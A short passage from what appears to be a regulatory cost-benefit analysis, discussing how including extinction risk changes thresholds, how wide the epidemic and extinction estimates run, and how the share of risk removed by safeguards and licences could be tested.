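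Counting extinction changes every threshold by a factor of 450, more than any other input does. By comparison, the low and high estimates in the table differ by a factor of about 50 for the epidemic and 80 for extinction. If the legislature leaves extinction out, as the legal bar probably requires for now, the most important input for safeguards and licences is the share of risk they remove. That share can be partly tested, unlike the probability of extinction. Researchers can check how often attackers get past a safeguard, and regulators can check how many developers a licence would cover.
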